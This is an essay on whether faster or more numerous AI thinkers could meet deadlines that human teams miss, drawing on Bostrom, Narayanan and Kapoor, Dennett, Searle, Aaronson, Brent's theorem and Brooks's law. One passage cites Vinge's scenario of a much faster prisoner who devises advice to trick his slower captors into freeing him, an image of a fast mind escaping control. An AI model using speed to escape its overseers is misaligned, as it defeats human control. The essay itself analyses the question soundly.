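# Can faster and larger-scale thinking do what no human team could finish in time?

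## What is the dedicated-analyst argument?

The dedicated-analyst argument is the claim that a sufficiently dedicated human analyst or team could work out anything an artificial intelligence (AI) system can work out from available information. It comes up in discussions of how much such systems really change. For example, when a program flags fraud in a company's accounts or finds a pattern in a mass of public records, someone may reply that anybody could have read the same material and a patient enough person would have found the same thing. If so, the program saved a good deal of work but didn't make anything newly possible.

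The name is only a label for this pattern of reasoning. No author is known to have argued under it, and the writers who come closest each assert a part of it, usually with qualifications that matter. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The information that the AI system uses is available to people as well.
2. Each step of the system's analysis is a step that a person can do.
3. People can organise themselves to do all the steps.
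4. Therefore, the AI system adds convenience and not ability.

Premise 1 only excludes cases where the system has data that nobody else has. How secure premise 2 is depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a single multiplication, premise 2 is true, because a clerk with a pencil can do every step of any program. But a single answer from a large AI system may take many billions of such steps, which makes premise 3 look hard to defend. If a step is something like reading a page and judging whether it matters, there are few enough steps for people to share out, but it is not obvious that a person would judge each page as the system does. A defender of the argument has to use the same size of step in premises 2 and 3.

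The larger problem is that "can" in premise 3 has two possible meanings. A task is feasible in principle if some finite series of steps would complete it, however long they take. It is feasible in time if the people, machines and money actually available would complete it before the deadline, the point after which the result no longer serves its purpose. In the first sense, premise 3 is true of almost any task, but it shows only that some finite amount of human work could also do what the AI system did, which few people ever doubted. In the second sense, premise 3 would support a much more interesting conclusion, but it is an empirical claim that someone has to check for each task.

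Getting the same result sooner can fairly be called a convenience when a task has no deadline. But "convenience" doesn't describe the difference between a flood warning that arrives before the flood and one that arrives after it, because the late warning gives people no time to prepare.

There are two ways to meet a deadline that one ordinary thinker would miss. One is to raise serial speed, or how fast one thinker completes steps that must be done in order. The other is to raise throughput, or how much work a team or system completes in a given time. Ten translators have ten times the throughput of one, but each letter still takes just as long to translate. An AI system may have either advantage or both, because it may think faster than a person and may run in many copies.

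In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between three kinds of minds far more capable than human ones. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book's third chapter, describes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human mind does, only faster, so that the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at work that they can divide and do in parallel. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans do things that other animals cannot. In the guide's example of the difference between speed and numbers, someone sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom also held that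 each form could eventually lead to the others, so all of them have the same "indirect reach" even though they differ in "direct reach", the tasks that each is already especially good at. Indirect reach closely resembles feasibility in principle, and neither accounts for how long the indirect route takes. Quality superintelligence would make premise 2 false, so anyone who expects it can reject the dedicated-analyst argument without mentioning deadlines. It is harder to say whether speed and numbers are enough to defeat the argument when premise 2 is true.

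### Four versions of the claim

"A sufficiently dedicated analyst or team" can mean at least four things: one analyst with unlimited time, an existing team before a deadline, a team of any size before a deadline, or a team equipped with ordinary software. An invented example shows how much depends on which meaning is used.

Suppose a ministry publishes 120,000 pages of contracts on a Monday morning, and parliament votes on the ministry's budget first thing on Friday. A newspaper wants to know before the vote which contracts went to firms owned by the minister's relatives. A careful reader gets through 40 pages an hour, so the total work (the hours one person would need to do every step) is 3,000 hours.

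One reporter with unlimited time could do the job. Working eight hours a day, she would have the right answer after 375 working days, or about a year and a half. The argument therefore holds, but it would also hold if the job took four hundred years and she lived that long, which is a reason not to be very impressed by it. We can learn a great deal about the information from what one analyst could do with unlimited time, but almost nothing about what anyone will find out.

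If the newspaper's existing team does the job instead, its five reporters have four working days before the vote, or 160 hours in total. In that time they can read 6,400 pages, a little over 5 percent of the pile. Good reporters will start with the most likely folders and may get lucky, but they cannot say on Friday that they have checked all the contracts, so the argument fails in this version.

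The answer changes again if the team can be any size, since 94 readers could cover the whole pile in four days. But the newspaper would have to find and brief them on Monday morning, and pay them. Readers would also need a way to connect their findings, such as an unfamiliar company on one page and its owner's name on a page a colleague had just read. If the vote were moved forward to Tuesday morning, the newspaper would need 375 readers and have no time to hire them. Allowing "a team of any size" ignores these difficulties by assuming that the team is assembled before the clock starts. Adding readers also doesn't help when each step depends on the result of the one before.

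Finally, suppose the original five use ordinary software to make the pages searchable and look for the surnames of the minister's relatives. If the search returns 5,000 pages, the team can read them in 125 hours and finish with 35 hours to spare. This is the strongest version of the argument, because it describes what competent people do when they have too much to read. But the reporters have answered a slightly easier question than the one they began with. They know which contracts name a relative, but a contract with a holding company that a cousin owns through a second holding company would still be unread among the other 115,000 pages. Whether that matters depends on how carefully the cousin hid his ownership.

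Another difficulty is that nobody has defined which software counts as "ordinary". An essay on the blog Windows on Theory argues that a contest between people and AI systems would be unlike chess, because people can and will use every tool they have, including tools now called AI. This may well be right about who would win, but it would be self-defeating as a defence of the dedicated-analyst argument. A team that can use the AI system in question can of course match it, so the team's success is no evidence that the system added only convenience. The fourth version of the argument is meaningful only if the team is limited to software it could have used had the AI system never existed, such as text search, spreadsheets and statistical packages.

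### Narayanan and Kapoor on human limits

The best-known recent argument related to this one comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and argues that its effects on society will be profound but gradual, however quickly the systems improve. Machines are far better than people at chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor think human limitations matter this much in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They stake this claim on the prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

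That is recognisably the version with a team and ordinary software, and it has a deadline, since an election forecast is worthless once the votes are in. But the essay does not make the whole dedicated-analyst argument. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say that people can match whatever AI does, and they give chess as a counterexample. Their reasoning is also different. In the dedicated-analyst argument, people could match the machine if they tried hard enough. Narayanan and Kapoor instead hypothesise that trained people already forecast nearly as well as possible, with performance close to the irreducible error, which is the error that remains however well a forecaster uses the available evidence.

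Their view of speed follows from this. In a guide to the essay, published later in 2025, they deny that forecasting is like chess, where large amounts of computation can give AI a "decisive speed advantage". They think forecasting requires fairly simple computations, though training and data can greatly improve the results. On this view, a well-trained team with simple tools can learn almost everything the evidence has to offer, and a machine that thinks a thousand times faster would reach much the same estimate.

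The inference is good if the best attainable answer is only slightly better than the team's, because extra speed then cannot improve accuracy much. But the guide offers only a hypothesis about how close teams are to that limit, with some reasons to find it plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes the natural test, which is whether AI forecasters level off at or slightly above the human level or continue far past it.

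The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, has objected to the premise. In the argument the guide quotes, he says that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded the best possible Brier score (a standard measure of how far a forecaster's probabilities were from what happened), so he sees no reason why people should be anywhere near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their claim is not about biology, because human ability in their sense includes training and tools, including AI, and rises as these improve. They add that the irreducible error is not fixed either, since better polling makes better forecasts possible.

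This answers the objection about the savanna, but it does not establish that today's teams are near the limit. If forecasters improve because polling has improved, the limit has risen too, and they may have been close to it all along. If they improve because somebody gave them a better method for using the same polls, they had room to improve before and may still have it. The guide also allows that AI-enabled research might improve the training of forecasters, which is slightly at odds with the idea that simple tools already suffice.

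A distinction in Narayanan's lecture slides for *AI as Normal Technology* makes this reasoning easier to assess. He sorts the limits to human abilities into computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing) and knowledge limits (as in medical research), and his thesis is that "most tasks aren't like chess". The slides offer little beyond the labels, but a natural reading is that people face a computational limit when they cannot do enough calculation, an intrinsic limit when the nature of the task means that more thought, past a certain point, does not make the product much better, and a knowledge limit when nobody yet has the facts and someone must collect them.

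On that reading, faster thinking helps directly with computational limits but does little about the others. Narayanan's keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), gives examples. He argues that no superintelligence will predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because the mathematics of chaotic systems rules it out. He thinks a surprising number of tasks have inherent limits of this kind, and that people have nearly reached them. New medical treatments depend on clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and take ten to fifteen years. Where people do fall short of what is possible, Narayanan attributes most of the gap to learning and tools, which people can acquire. He describes the future as a race between humans augmented by AI and AI systems acting alone. That race doesn't test the dedicated-analyst argument because,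 as already noted, the humans in it rely on AI.

However, the three labels describe kinds of task, while a deadline applies to a particular job. Narayanan's example of an intrinsic limit is writing, which is fair for a single letter that someone has a week to compose. But if someone needs 40,000 different letters by Friday, each answering a different complaint, the main obstacle is the number of hours in the week. That job has a computational limit, even though the task is still writing. Similarly, a team that spends a month forecasting one election may be about as accurate as anyone could be, but that doesn't show whether it could keep ten thousand forecasts up to date every hour. So many jobs may have a computational limit, as chess does, even if most kinds of task don't.

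A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly also argues that *AI as Normal Technology* only touches on the risks of scale, by which it means the power to do things in greater volume and faster than before. In its hiring example, employers used to turn away qualified women and minority applicants one at a time, and a person had to bear the burden of making each unjust decision. An automated system needs no new insight to reject applicants on the same grounds, but it does so without anyone having to bear that burden.

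The security writer Bruce Schneier comes closer to stating the first half of the dedicated-analyst argument and rejecting the second. On his blog, Schneier on Security (2024), he predicts that AI will affect every aspect of society mostly by doing things that humans already do perfectly competently. This is premise 2, or close to it. But he holds that a task changes when AI takes it over, whether in speed, scale, scope or sophistication. He thinks AI stock traders are a problem because they are faster than human traders, and would be a problem even if they traded no better.

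Schneier attributes the computer's superiority at chess to more sophisticated strategies, while Narayanan and Kapoor attribute it to computation and speed. Both may be right, since a program that examines enough positions will find plans that look sophisticated to anyone who examined fewer. Yet a person could in principle do every calculation behind the program's move by hand. The dedicated-analyst argument therefore holds for chess when the player has unlimited time for each move, but it fails under tournament rules, where a player who runs out of time can lose.

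## Is speed a difference of degree or of kind?

If one clerk adds a column of figures in an hour and another adds it in a minute, they get the same total, so they seem to differ only in degree. The same reasoning applies to computers. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing worked out what people can calculate by following fixed rules. In *Could a Machine Think?*, the philosophers Churchland and Churchland (1990) explain that, as a result, a very simple machine can calculate anything that any rote procedure can, given the right program, enough memory and enough time. The machine only reads a symbol, looks up a rule, writes a symbol and moves on to the next one. A clerk with a pencil can follow the same steps and so carry out any program, which is why the computer's only advantage seems to be that it finishes sooner.

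This argument is hard to fault as a claim about what is feasible in principle, but it relies on a very generous sense of "can". Suppose an AI system takes ten billion elementary steps to produce an answer. A person who did one step per second and never slept would need about 317 years to do the same. If she made one mistake in every ten thousand steps, she would make a million in total, and to catch them she would have to redo the whole calculation, probably more than once. The argument doesn't require anyone to finish in a lifetime, so later generations of clerks could take over from her.

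She also needs the program, because it contains the rules she would follow, and the obvious place to get it is the AI system itself. If she copies the program and carries it out by hand, she shows that a person can execute the system's method, but not that she would have found that method, or an equally good one, on her own. The dedicated-analyst argument is about people who work the answer out for themselves, so calculation by hand supports it less directly than it first seems to.

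### Is a slow thinker still a thinker?

The best-known example of calculation by hand in philosophy is a thought experiment called the Chinese room. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, matches the symbols by their shapes and passes out answers that a native speaker might have given. He does by hand what a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands neither the questions nor his answers. He concludes that running a program is not enough to give anything a mind.

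A man who shuffled symbols in this way would take absurdly long to answer even a simple question. In *Fast Thinking*, a chapter of *The Intentional Stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) thinks this slowness matters a great deal. He discusses *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A critic had objected that such beings could not have brains, because a brain's wiring has to cross over itself, which is impossible in two dimensions. Dennett answers that signals could take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could then be as richly connected as anyone likes, but it would be slow. Dennett thinks a creature is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is, if it cannot work out what is happening around it fast enough to look after itself.

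He then compares two machines that run the same program and compute the same function, one a million times slower than the other. If the fast machine needs a second to notice an approaching car, the slow one needs eleven and a half days. Only the fast machine can guide a body through the world, and it is the only one Dennett is willing to call "literally a mind." He thinks a mind has to be fast relative to its surroundings, so if everything that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down a hundredfold and lose nothing. He doesn't think that some mysterious new property appears above a certain speed.

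Dennett's example from missile defence is the most like a case with a deadline. He imagines someone defending the American plan to shoot down missiles in flight by insisting that programmers could definitely write the right software, although it would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything, and he expects this to reassure nobody.

In the chapter, Dennett bet that only an organic brain could be fast enough to control clever behaviour in real time. He based this partly on an estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about a hundred thousand times as many as the parallel computers of the day. He admitted that the argument was far from conclusive, and it relied on facts about hardware that have since changed a good deal. His point about relative speed doesn't depend on the bet.

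Churchland and Churchland answer Searle with an analogy. Soon after James Clerk Maxwell proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves, a sceptic could have waved a magnet up and down in a dark room, seen no light, and concluded that Maxwell was wrong. The magnet would have produced electromagnetic waves, but it would have moved too slowly, by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>, for human eyes to detect them. Similarly, the apparent absence of understanding in Searle's room doesn't prove that symbol manipulation could never produce it.

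The Churchlands use the luminous room to show that Searle has assumed what he needs to prove, though they agree with him that the Chinese room understands nothing. Their example also shows that the same difference can be correctly described as one of degree or of kind. A physicist can say that the waves from the magnet and the waves from a lamp differ only in frequency and strength, which are matters of degree. Someone who wants to read a book in that room can call it a difference of kind, because only the lamp gives light to read by.

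Dennett complained in *The New York Review of Books* that Searle had not replied to *Fast Thinking*, but it is fairly clear what Searle would say. Churchland and Churchland report his view that speed is strictly irrelevant, because a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. In his own article, Searle replies to them that the analogy with light fails, because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas symbols considered purely as symbols can only bring about the next step of the program. He also points out that a serial machine can compute anything that a parallel machine can, so if one man following the rules doesn't understand Chinese, a gymnasium full of men sharing the work won't either.

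This is partly right. Someone who takes forty years to understand a proof really does understand it, just as someone who takes an afternoon does. Dennett himself mentions patients with Parkinson's disease whose brains may be normal but very slow, and says the condition is crippling either way. It is, but most of us would not conclude that these patients have no minds. It would also be odd if a machine stopped having a mind because somebody moved it to a busier street, where it had to react faster.

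However, Searle's objection concerns what it takes to understand something, and nobody doubts that human analysts understand what they read. Even if he is right about the Chinese room, that doesn't change how fast an analyst can work. Dennett quotes a private remark in which Searle says that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant" to whether something has a mind, but those powers matter a great deal to whether it can catch a missile. The dedicated-analyst argument is about what people can get done, so Dennett's use of "can" suits it better, even if he is wrong about what deserves to be called a mind.

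### How the number of steps grows

Dennett's case depends on surroundings that keep changing while the thinker thinks. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) draws on mathematics to reach a similar distrust of claims about what is possible "in principle". He argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to whether a problem is computable and too little to how the number of steps grows as the problem gets bigger.

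Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the method taught in schools takes roughly a million steps. At three seconds a step, a person working without rest would finish in about five weeks. Two 2,000-digit numbers would take four times as long, which is still feasible. The number of steps grows roughly as *n*<sup>2</sup>, where *n* is the number of digits in each number.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a mathematical statement has a proof that fits into *n* binary symbols. One sure method is to check every possible string of that length. But there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings, so each extra symbol doubles the work. When *n* is 1,000, Aaronson says, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer can finish. The task is still possible in principle, so anyone who uses "can" in that sense must accept that a sufficiently dedicated analyst can settle the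 matter this way, which seems a good reason to want a different sense of "can".

The logician Kurt Gödel had already recognized how much depends on the number of steps. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, he asked whether a machine could find such proofs in a number of steps proportional to *n* or *n*<sup>2</sup>. If so, he wrote, it would have "consequences of the greatest magnitude", because machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. The slow method has always been available, but it has not replaced mathematicians. Gödel's question is closely related to what computer scientists now call the P versus NP problem, and Aaronson reports that nearly all specialists work on the assumption that no such fast method exists.

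Specialists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, and inefficient if that number grows exponentially, as 2<sup>*n*</sup> does. Aaronson admits this is a rough rule. A method that took *n*<sup>10,000</sup> steps would count as efficient but be useless, while one that took 1.00000001<sup>*n*</sup> steps would count as inefficient but be quick for any ordinary problem. Such cases are rare enough in practice that the rule still works well.

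Aaronson applies the same thinking to knowledge, with an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can soon confirm that 43 times 37 is 1,591, but most would be stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1,591, although the answer contains the same information. Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method for answering questions of a certain type, and that we should add "in a reasonable amount of time". I would extend this idea to deadlines and say that an analyst who has every relevant document doesn't know what follows from them until she can work it out in time for the answer to be useful.

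None of this proves that a faster thinker differs in kind from a slower one. Aaronson sets aside gaps like the one between *n* steps and 2*n* steps because they depend too much on current technology. By his standard, a machine that runs a person's own method a million times faster doesn't differ in kind from the person. It also isn't much better at trying every possible proof. If each extra symbol doubles the work, proofs twenty symbols longer take about a million times as long to search, which uses up the machine's whole advantage.

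A task can also be efficient by Aaronson's standard and still take too long. The work of reading the ministry's contracts grew only in proportion to the number of pages, but the newspaper's five reporters did not finish before the vote. Aaronson gives good reasons not to infer "possible" from "computable", but we still have to estimate how many hours the work will take to know whether a particular team will finish on time.

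### Is speed worth much without quality?

Some people worry instead that speed adds little unless the thinking is good to begin with. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that is more than that. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, but the result would presumably still be a dog's mind, only with more experience. Vinge adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

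But Vinge thought that speed alone could matter. In the same passage he imagines a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than he does, and expects that within a few years of his own time the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set him free. Ten years of planning would take just over five minutes for the captors. Speed helps the prisoner far more than the dog because he can already plan an escape, while the dog cannot take even the first step towards a human insight. The dedicated-analyst argument assumes that people can do every step of the analysis, so the prisoner is the better comparison for a faster analyst.

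Applied to humans, the worry is that ten thousand average physicists would not have found general relativity. This is plausible, but nobody can run the experiment, and the historical record is hard to interpret. In the discussion attached to *Superintelligence 5*, one reader observes that Europe produced Newton when it had far fewer people, and claims that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames the way science is organised. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. A graphene researcher says each experiment in that field had to be much harder than the last. Another reader concedes that all these explanations fit the same facts.

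The claim is about the number of physicists. Ten thousand physicists working for a year have one year each, whereas a single physicist sped up ten thousand times has ten thousand years to build on his own results. He might find general relativity, or he might develop a mistaken alternative. We don't know which, and we can't infer it from what the ten thousand would do.

Speed and quality of thinking shorten tasks in different ways. Someone who thinks ten times faster finishes every piece of thinking in a tenth of the time, while an improvement in quality may do nothing for most tasks but make one of them almost instantaneous. Suppose a clerk has to add up all the whole numbers from one to a million. At ten seconds per addition, she needs nearly four months without sleep, and a clerk ten times as fast still needs eleven and a half days. A third clerk notices that the first and last numbers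 add up to 1,000,001, as do the second and the second-to-last, and so on for 500,000 pairs, so he needs only one multiplication. If this takes him a minute, the first clerk would have to work more than 160,000 times faster to match him, and much faster still if the list ran to a billion.

Aaronson gives an example in which people had this advantage over machines. It is obvious that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. But when researchers translated the problem into a logical formula, the standard programs of the time tried one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. They could examine possibilities millions of times faster than a person, but that speed did not help. Churchland and Churchland describe a similar case from the computer vision of the 1970s and 1980s. Signals travelled about a million times faster in a computer than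 in a brain, yet the computer took far longer to recognise an object. They attribute this to the computer's design, which was wrong for the task.

Quality of thought matters partly because it saves time, and a faster thinker can sometimes make up the difference by checking more often or trying more methods. Once the third clerk has explained his pairs, anybody can use them, so his insight leaves no lasting gap in what people can do in principle. But if the total was due that afternoon, an explanation the following week would not help the other two clerks.

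Whether a difference in speed is a difference in kind therefore depends on the deadline. If a team has 32 working hours for a job that takes 35, working 10 percent faster lets it finish in time. But a team trying every possible proof of a thousand symbols would not come close to finishing even if it worked a million times faster. The in-principle version of the dedicated-analyst argument holds whether the work will be ready on Thursday or in 317 years, so a newspaper editor who accepts it still doesn't know if the work will be done before the paper goes to print.

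## When can a larger team make up for slower thinking?

Ninety-four readers could have checked the ministry's contracts before the Friday vote because they could read the pages in any order. Many tasks don't divide so easily. Suppose the newspaper wants to know who ultimately owns one contractor. The contractor belongs to a chain of holding companies, and only a company's own filing names its owner, so the reporters have to read the filings in order. If there are 40 companies in the chain and each filing takes an hour to find and read, the search takes 40 hours. The vote is only 32 working hours away, so even a thousand reporters couldn't finish in time.

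Two quantities explain the difference. One is the total work, *W*, which was 3,000 hours of one person's time for the contracts. The other is the longest chain, *S*, which computer scientists call the span. It is the number of hours in the longest series of steps where each needs the result of the one before. *The Work-Span Cost Model* (Westrick, 2025) represents each step as a dot, with an arrow to every step that has to wait for it. The work is then the number of dots, and the span is the length of the longest path along the arrows.

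For the trail of companies, *W* and *S* are both 40 hours. For the contracts, if no page depends on any other, *S* is only the minute and a half it takes to read one page.

### How long does a team need?

Suppose *p* equally fast people share a task and finish it in *T* hours. They can do at most *p* hours of work in each hour, so *T* is at least *W*/*p*. They also have to do the steps of the longest chain one after another, so *T* is at least *S*. The team therefore needs at least *W*/*p* or *S* hours, whichever is larger.

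There is also an upper limit, as long as nobody sits idle while a step is ready to start. An hour is slack if at least one person has nothing to do. During a slack hour, the others must be doing every ready step, including the next step of the longest remaining chain. This shortens that chain by an hour, so there can be at most *S* slack hours.

Let *I* be the number of slack hours. In each of them at least one person is working, and in each of the other *T* − *I* hours all *p* people are. So

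*W* ≥ *p*(*T* − *I*) + *I*, which rearranges to *T* ≤ (*W* − *I*)/*p* + *I*.

The right-hand side is largest when *I* is as large as it can be, which is *S*. This gives

*T* ≤ (*W* − *S*)/*p* + *S*.

The result is known as Brent's theorem, after the mathematician Richard Brent, who proved it in a few lines in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974) as a step towards a larger result. His proof takes a plan for unlimited processors and works out how long *p* processors would take over each round. The version for teams that merely avoid idleness is simple enough to be a student exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in *Homework 5* (Amarasinghe, Leiserson and Ragan-Kelley, 2021).

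Westrick uses a slightly looser limit, *W*/*p* + *S*, and points out that it is never more than twice the larger of *W*/*p* and *S*. A team that follows the rule and plans nothing else therefore takes at most twice as long as the best-organised team of the same size. Better scheduling could at most halve that team's time, which isn't enough for a job that needs to go ten times faster.

### A job with 72 hours to go

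Suppose a job takes 10,000 hours of work, is due in 72 hours, and is worked on round the clock. If the longest chain of dependent steps takes 20 hours, the team has 52 hours for the other 9,980 hours of work. Dividing 9,980 by 52 gives just under 192, so 192 people are enough, however the steps depend on one another. Fewer than 139 people could not do 10,000 hours of work in 72 hours even if nobody ever waited. With 139 to 191 people, whether the team finishes in time depends on the details of the job.

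It is generous to assume that people work round the clock, since keeping 192 of them at work at every hour takes 576 people in three shifts. If the office closes at night, the team has only 24 working hours in the three days, and the chain takes 20 of them. The team would then need 2,495 people to be sure of finishing.

Now suppose that the longest chain is 200 hours and everything else stays the same. Even an unlimited team needs 200 hours, so no number of people can finish in 72. But a thinker who does every step ten times faster reduces the total work to 1,000 hours and the chain to 20. Dividing the other 980 hours of work by the 52 hours left after the chain gives 18.8, so 19 copies of this thinker are enough.

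The same calculation for other speeds gives these numbers:

| Speed compared with a person | Longest chain | Thinkers who are sure to finish in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 hours | no number is enough |
| 2 | 100 hours | no number is enough |
| 3 | 67 hours | 613 |
| 5 | 40 hours | 62 |
| 10 | 20 hours | 19 |
| 20 | 10 hours | 8 |
| 139 | 1.4 hours | 1 |

A thinker has to be about 2.8 times as fast as a person before the job becomes possible, because adding ordinary colleagues doesn't shorten the chain of steps that must be done in order. Beyond that point, a little more speed replaces a great many colleagues, and a thinker 139 times as fast as a person can do the job alone. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI safety, gives the similar example of a company, which could never program an operating system in one minute however many people it employed.

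The dedicated-analyst argument, when it allows "a team of any size", fails whenever the longest chain would take more time than remains before the deadline. It may well succeed when the chain is much shorter, if somebody can find enough people.

### Can a team shorten the chain?

In practice, the editor won't know how long the longest chain is, but she could estimate it if two teams of different sizes had already done the job. In the exercise by Amarasinghe and colleagues, a program takes 100 seconds on 4 processors and 10 seconds on 64. The longest chain takes at most 10 seconds, since the larger machine finished in that time, and the upper limit on finishing time implies that it takes at least 3.8 seconds. The total work must be between 370 and 400 seconds. So no number of processors would run the program much more than a hundred times faster than one processor does. People vary more than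 processors, so the same method would give a rougher estimate for them.

The length of the chain also depends on the method. The clerk who added up the whole numbers from one to a million needed nearly four months, at ten seconds per addition. If she keeps a running total, helpers can't speed her up, because each addition needs the result of the last. But half a million clerks could each add one pair of numbers, then half of them could add the results in pairs, and so on. They would still do 999,999 additions, but in a chain of 20 steps, which would take 200 seconds if passing the slips of paper took no time. Westrick analyses a computer program that adds numbers in this way.

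Brent's main result is a more surprising example of the same thing. He proved that, with enough processors, an arithmetical expression with *n* terms never needs a chain of more than about 4 log<sub>2</sub> *n* steps, however deeply its brackets are nested, even though each bracket seems to have to wait for the one inside it. For a million terms, that is about 80 steps. The method can take up to ten times as many operations, so a large team does extra work to shorten the chain.

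Most computer scientists believe that such a rearrangement doesn't always exist, though a defender of the dedicated-analyst argument might hope that it does. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. Several people could fill in different blanks of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard one each blank depends on the others, so extra people mostly wait. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding people speeds up only the easy ones.

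A circuit's depth is its longest chain of steps, and its width is roughly the number of steps done at once. Under their formal definition, a problem is parallel if some circuit solves it with a depth that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input's size, and a width that grows no faster than a power of the size itself. Any other problem is inherently serial. One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off, where eight simple rules determine each cell's next state from its own state and its neighbours'. In general, there is no better way to find a cell's state after a thousand rounds than to work through the rounds.

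That conclusion depends on the unproved assumption that some problems with reasonably quick solutions are not parallel in this sense. Liu and colleagues also note that a problem can be serial in the worst case even when most of the cases people meet are easy to divide, and that a parallel method may give an approximate answer that is good enough. Both points matter for an analyst with a deadline, who usually has one particular case and may be content with an approximation. Someone who says a larger team could have met the deadline can therefore point to a better method, but only one that the team had.

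### What does it cost to work together?

Brent's theorem overstates the benefit of a large team. Brent says he ignores the time needed to fetch data, store results and communicate. The theorem also assumes that everyone is equally good at every step and that it is always clear which steps are ready. In an investigation, people often learn what the later steps are only by doing the earlier ones.

The upper limit also leaves out any work that a team creates and one person wouldn't have. *Parallel Work Inflation, Memory Effects, and their Empirical Analysis* (2017) calls this work inflation and replaces the upper limit with an exact equation. Leaving aside scheduling overhead, the finishing time is *W*/*p* plus each processor's average share of the idle time and of the extra work. The paper is about computers, but the equation applies equally to an office. If everyone on the 72-hour job with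 the 20-hour chain first has to spend ten hours on background reading, the team needs 238 people instead of 192. If the reading takes 52 hours or more, the method that guaranteed the team would finish in time no longer does, however many people it has.

The best-known warning that a larger team can be slower comes from Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360. He added programmers when the project fell behind, and later concluded that this had delayed it further. His book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) contains what is now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called the law an outrageous oversimplification, but it is easy to see how adding people can delay a project.

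Suppose five programmers have 200 hours of work left, so they will finish in 40 hours. Their manager adds two newcomers, each of whom needs 30 hours of teaching from an experienced colleague. During those 30 hours, the other three programmers complete 90 hours of work. All seven then share the remaining 110 hours, which takes them almost another 16, so they finish nearly six hours later than the original five would have. If 1,000 hours of work had been left, the newcomers would have saved 40 hours. Brooks's law applies to people who join late, and it doesn't imply that large teams are slow from the start. But a team under pressure often discovers that it is too small only when the deadline is near.

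Brooks also pointed to communication between team members. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each person can talk to *n* − 1 others and *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 192 people form 18,336.

Suppose that every pair of people on the job with the 20-hour chain needs one ten-minute conversation. Each of the 192 people then spends nearly 32 hours talking, on top of 52 hours of work, and the team misses the deadline. A larger team has less work per person but more conversations. The total is lowest with about 245 people, who each spend nearly 41 hours working and nearly 41 hours talking, which is still more than the 72 hours available. If each pair needs only three minutes, 254 people can finish in time, but 1,500 would be too many because each would spend almost 75 hours on conversations alone.

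Few organisations have everyone talk to everyone else. They can instead have everyone report to one coordinator, which cuts the number of conversations among 192 people to 191. But she has to take part in all of them, and at ten minutes each they take her nearly 32 hours. If she appoints twelve team leaders, nobody needs more than about sixteen conversations. However, findings then reach her second-hand, and two readers in different groups may never learn that what they found belongs together.

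### Experiments with teams

These examples only show how much time and effort coordination could take, and measuring how much it does take requires an experiment. Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) ran one in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*. The task was crisis mapping, in which volunteers read messages from a disaster area and mark the damage on a map for relief agencies. The researchers hired people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and randomly assigned them to 47 teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Every team had one hour and the same 1,567 tweets about a typhoon that struck the Philippines in 2012. Members could talk in chat rooms and edit each other's reports, but nobody told them how to organise themselves. Their pay depended partly on how well their team did.

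Larger teams made better maps. Mao and colleagues scored each map by combining precision, the share of a team's reports that were right, with recall, the share of the 49 known events that the team found. They had thought it quite possible that beyond some size new members would cause more confusion than they were worth, as Brooks's law suggests. Many people in the larger teams complained that there were too many of them to coordinate, but scores kept rising with the hours people worked. The signs of diminishing returns were not statistically significant.

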